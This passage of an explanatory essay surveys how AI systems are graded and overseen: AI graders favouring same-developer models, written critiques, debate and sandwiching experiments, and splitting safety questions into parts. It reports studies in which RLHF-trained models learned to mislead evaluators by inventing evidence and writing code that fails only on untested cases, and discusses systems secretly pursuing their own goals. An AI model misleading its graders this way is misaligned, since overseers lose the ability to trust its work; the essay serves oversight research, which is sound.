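The AI grader barely did better than a program that approved everything. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, and the AI grader passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy document. A version using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, still passed 6 without the document. When given the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

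The simple rule also caught all 11, but it was bound to, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the key didn't call for, and the rule flags every such change. The stronger evidence for the rule is in the table, where it did much better than the basic AI grader on two of the three questions.

The policy column shows how human disagreement limits validation. The two labellers at first agreed on only 65% of conversations. After meeting to clarify the criterion, they agreed on 74%, but most of that agreement could have arisen by chance. No method beat the program that always answers "yes", but the labels were so uncertain that even a good method might not have stood out. The labellers were Im and a colleague, so they may also have shared some assumptions.

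### When the grader makes the model's mistakes

An AI grader can be accurate on most work and still overrate one model. Suppose two models each write 100 legal memos, and 70 of each set are sound. The grader comes from the same developer as the first model and makes the same errors about the law, which account for 20 of that model's 30 flawed memos. The grader passes all sound memos and catches 80% of the flaws that don't result from those errors.

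| | Model from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memos | 70 | 70 |
| Flawed memos based on beliefs the grader shares | 20 | 0 |
| Other flawed memos | 10 | 30 |
| Flawed memos caught | 8 | 24 |
| Memos passed | 92 | 76 |

The two models are equally good, but one appears 16 points better. If the developer validated the grader only on the second model's memos, experts would agree with it on 94 of 100, and that result would give no reason to suspect a problem. On the first model's memos, experts would agree with it on only 78 of 100. Researchers therefore need to validate an AI grader separately on the work of each model it grades.

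GDPval offers some evidence that this happens in practice. The GPT-5 grader came closest to matching human agreement on models from other developers, and agreed less with human graders on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models often favour their own answers. Im's study can't show how large the effect is, because OpenAI made all the agents and AI graders in it.

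Keeping the grading model out of the test helps only partly. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade nine other models' messages to a pilot, so that no model would grade itself, and had a human expert grade a sample. But two of the nine models were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which may well share some of GPT-5.5's tendencies. Adding a grader from another developer would give a partial check, since a model rated highly only by its own developer's grader should be examined further. Models from different developers can still share a mistake learned from the same human writing. An expert will catch such a mistake only if she knows the subject better than the models do. Otherwise she may need help, for example from a model that criticises the work or argues the other side.

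## Helping graders who know less than the system

An expert who knows less than a system may still be able to grade it, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right.

Most of this advantage disappears with the lease memo. A memo can omit a court decision that changes the advice, and to rule that out, a partner has to search the case law herself, which is much of the work of writing the memo. A critic can help by naming a missing decision, which she then only has to look up. But if the critic finds nothing, the partner still can't be sure that the memo is complete.

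Language models also seem to judge solutions better than they produce them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Working alone, the models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks, and they correctly judged whether proposed solutions were right 76% to 91% of the time. Their advantage at judging is smaller than these figures suggest, because a judge who approved every solution would be right about 60% to 74% of the time.

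Sometimes the better answer is harder to defend. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may choose the likeliest word from many small patterns it can't explain, while a less likely word has a neat argument in its favour. A judge who relies on the arguments will then prefer the worse answer.

### Testing the help on questions that experts can answer

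Researchers call the search for ways to help such graders scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. It would be risky to wait for a system that outperforms every expert before finding out whether a procedure works. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test that researchers can run earlier, now known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

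1. Choose questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts can't.
2. Have non-experts judge answers to some of the questions without help and to others with it.
3. Compare their verdicts with those of the experts.

Burns and colleagues compared learners with their teachers by measuring the share of a gap that was closed, and the same measure works for help given to non-experts. If non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, and experts are right 95% of the time, the help closes 20 of the 35 percentage points between non-experts and experts, or about 57% of the gap.

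In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest form of help, a chat with an unreliable language model. People answered exam questions and questions about long stories, and their answers were checked against an answer key instead of by experts. Those who could chat with the model did substantially better than people working alone and better than the model alone. Beating the model matters because people who merely copied it would only have matched its score.

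A test like this needs someone who knows the answers, so it can't show whether the help will work once nobody does. Non-experts may succeed only because the model makes mistakes that people already know how to recognise. A system that has surpassed the experts could make new kinds of mistakes that the test doesn't include.

Researchers can at least check whether the help gets less effective as the gap in ability widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested this in four games, including debate and a game about hidden weaknesses in code. Successful oversight became rarer in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

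### Written critiques

In the simplest form of help from a critic, a second model (or another copy of the first) reads the system's answer and lists specific flaws, and the grader checks each point before deciding. Recchia and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who didn't.

Critics can also report flaws that don't exist. Suppose 70 of 100 legal memos are sound, and a critic points out a real flaw in 24 of the 30 flawed memos but also invents a flaw in 14 of the 70 sound ones.

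| What the partner does | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Approves every memo | 70 |
| Rejects every memo that the critic objects to | 80 |
| Checks each objection, and sees through half of the invented ones | 87 |

The last row assumes that the partner recognises every real flaw once she has read about it. If the critic's objections are too technical for her to check, she again has to either trust or ignore them.

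It is hard to predict how this will change as models improve. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise.

Most tests of these methods also count only the verdict. A grader who rejects a faulty proof because of a step that was correct gets full credit, even though the same reasoning would lead her to reject a sound proof. Recchia and colleagues built five data sets, covering fields from medicine to programming, in which experts had marked where each flawed solution goes wrong. Researchers can use them to check whether a grader found the real mistake.

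### How a debate works

In a debate, the critic has an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, even when the judge knows much less than either side.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates as follows:

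1. Two copies of a language model receive a question with two possible answers, and each has to defend a different one.
2. Both write an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's.
3. In each of two further rounds, both read everything written so far and then write again at the same time.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In the early experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This shows how easily a consultant can mislead the judge, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat, since a real adviser would rarely be wrong that often.

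### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't or didn't have time to, which made the judge the non-expert.

Two early experiments with human debaters and human judges, in 2022, found that debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that, with skilled human debaters, judges reached the right answer significantly more often after a debate than after a consultation. But debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help.

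Khan and colleagues got better results from language models. A program checked every quotation from the story and marked the genuine ones, so the judge would notice if debaters invented evidence. The researchers also had the models draft 16 versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, selected after a training phase, made 953 decisions in the main test.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
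|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Able to read the story | At least 89% (estimate) | 93% |

For the model judges, debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between having no help and reading the story. For the human judges, it closed nearly all of the gap if people who read the story are 89% accurate. But that figure came from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect the true one to be higher.

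Persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, because better arguments helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. The judges became less accurate when a consultant was persuasive, since there was no opponent to rebut false arguments.

The human judges were also more accurate when they were confident. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% sure of their verdict, their accuracy was 94%. A grader could rely on debate for those questions and send the rest to someone with more time.

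Much of this success may come from finding evidence rather than better judgment. Someone who hasn't read the story gains a lot from seeing the two or three sentences that settle the question. A mathematician who has the whole proof but can't follow page 700 has a different problem. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was having more information, and that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could have made up a story to fit the wrong answer.

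### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In most of the tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three of the four judge models were weaker.

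Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with a debate than when it answered alone, though every judge did best when it could read the text itself. On the tasks that hid nothing, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone. On the text-only tasks in this group, it helped GPT-3.5 by a statistically significant margin and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better without the debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

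Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones. These effects can cancel out, for example when the model defends the right answer to 84 of 100 questions.

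| | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 84 | 70 of 84 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 78 |

The judge's accuracy is the same, but debate is better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. This is often the case in training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

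### The 2026 study of critics and weak judges

Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks where the judge has all the information, using newer models and a format closer to an ordinary review. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, is free to agree or disagree with it. Both argue their case over two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, they also used consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

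The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule behind colored grids. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores well on plain accuracy whenever most solutions are correct. If 70 of 100 are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

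| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
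| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five judges. In the first pairing, the critic's opening statement alone cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and barely changed its verdicts on correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had been rejecting too many correct solutions. After it read the critic, its approval rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

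Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore skip the rebuttals.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings. Since both conditions failed together, the study can't show whether the failure of one alone would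 prevent a gain.

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The researchers repeated the first pairing with a judge as large as the debaters. The table shows macro-F1 for both judges.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The solution and the critic's first statement | 84.6 | 84.7 |
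| The full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

A stronger judge with no help scored almost as high as the weaker judge with a critic. Simpler instructions also helped the weaker judge in the consultancy, and cut its gain from debate in half, to 7.3 points. But a better judge isn't always available, and there may be none for a system that has surpassed every expert.

In the three successful pairings, the judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict alone with about the same result. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might be trying to mislead. The experiment shows that a weak judge can make use of a better critic, but no critic in this study had a reason to mislead, so it doesn't show whether a weak judge can resist a dishonest one.

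### When training rewards persuasion

Graders also influence the systems they grade. Developers often train language models by having people rate answers, training a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then training the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people give high ratings to answers that only look correct, the language model may learn to produce more of them.

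*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether this happens. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people evaluate the models' answers to 250 questions from each task, before and after training. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the story and the model's argument and choose between two answers. For the programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

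The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because in a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
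|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly improved. In the first column, the evaluators did worse than chance, so the arguments must have misled them. On the stories, the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that failed only on cases the students were unlikely to test.

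A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the code had cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story text. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so there was little left to reward except persuasiveness.

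Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer language model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as rewards rose. They examined only one of the three set-ups this way and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

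In a reply included in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common because many companies can't afford to train on them. They withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. That is a fair defence of using a weak grader, but it doesn't explain why the language model also had to answer without the text. The original paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice.

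The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Khan and colleagues similarly found that selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness lowered judges' accuracy when no opponent could reply. The risk therefore seems real, although the story experiments don't show how large it is in ordinary training.

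Developers can also reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a small model learned to tell correct solutions from deliberately misleading ones, while a larger model learned to write solutions that the small one could verify. The larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems became easier to follow but somewhat less accurate.

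### Splitting a hard question into parts

If a question is too hard to judge as a whole, a grader can try to split it into easier parts. This works well for a long proof, because the proof is valid if every step is valid, and a mathematician can check one step at a time. It works less well for the lease memo. Any clerk can check whether a cited case exists, but two good lawyers may still disagree about whether a court would consider the leaking roof serious enough to end the lease.

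*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this objection about a much larger question. It considers plans to have AI agents do the research meant to establish whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. Somebody then has to combine many results into one probability that the system isn't secretly working towards goals of its own.

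They first argue that some parts of the question will remain matters of judgment. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different system. Experts who agree on every measurement may still disagree about this, and a mistake here can invalidate the conclusion.

They also point out that the parts can share errors. Suppose ten studies each report that the new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study misleading, the chance is at least 5%. A grader could judge each study correctly and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

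Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to be worse when AI agents do the research. The agents may be copies of one model and so share its mistakes. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, an effect Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

The paper concedes that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The experts don't have to agree on every part. If the lawyers disagree about the roof but the break clause is enough to end the lease, the client gets the same advice whichever of them is right. A grader can check for such cases by working out the conclusion that follows from each expert's answer, and report a range when the conclusions differ.

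Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could break a vague judgment into objections that a judge can check one by one, although they haven't tested this on open-ended work. Debate would help with the first problem more than the second. Most versions of debate rely on a chain of reasoning in which each step is either right or wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this gives no way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

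Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems can already partly account for shared errors by drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence rest on the same assumptions, then using it to calculate the overall probability. But the network can include only the connections somebody has noticed. Relying on a few decisive experiments instead of hundreds of studies would leave fewer connections to miss, though someone would have to choose the experiments well.

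In most sciences, later work eventually exposes a mistake of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the correction may come too late for a safety assessment, because people could release a dangerous system based on the assessment. Their objection is therefore weaker for research in which a wrong conclusion does little harm before someone corrects it.

One proposal is to test possible solutions on questions with known answers. Non-experts could try out a method of assistance on judgments that specialists can already make, or on finished research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen. Researchers could also ask a system to forecast groups of related events. If it gives each of ten banks a 5% chance of failing, it should also account for the possibility that a single financial crisis could cause several to fail at once.
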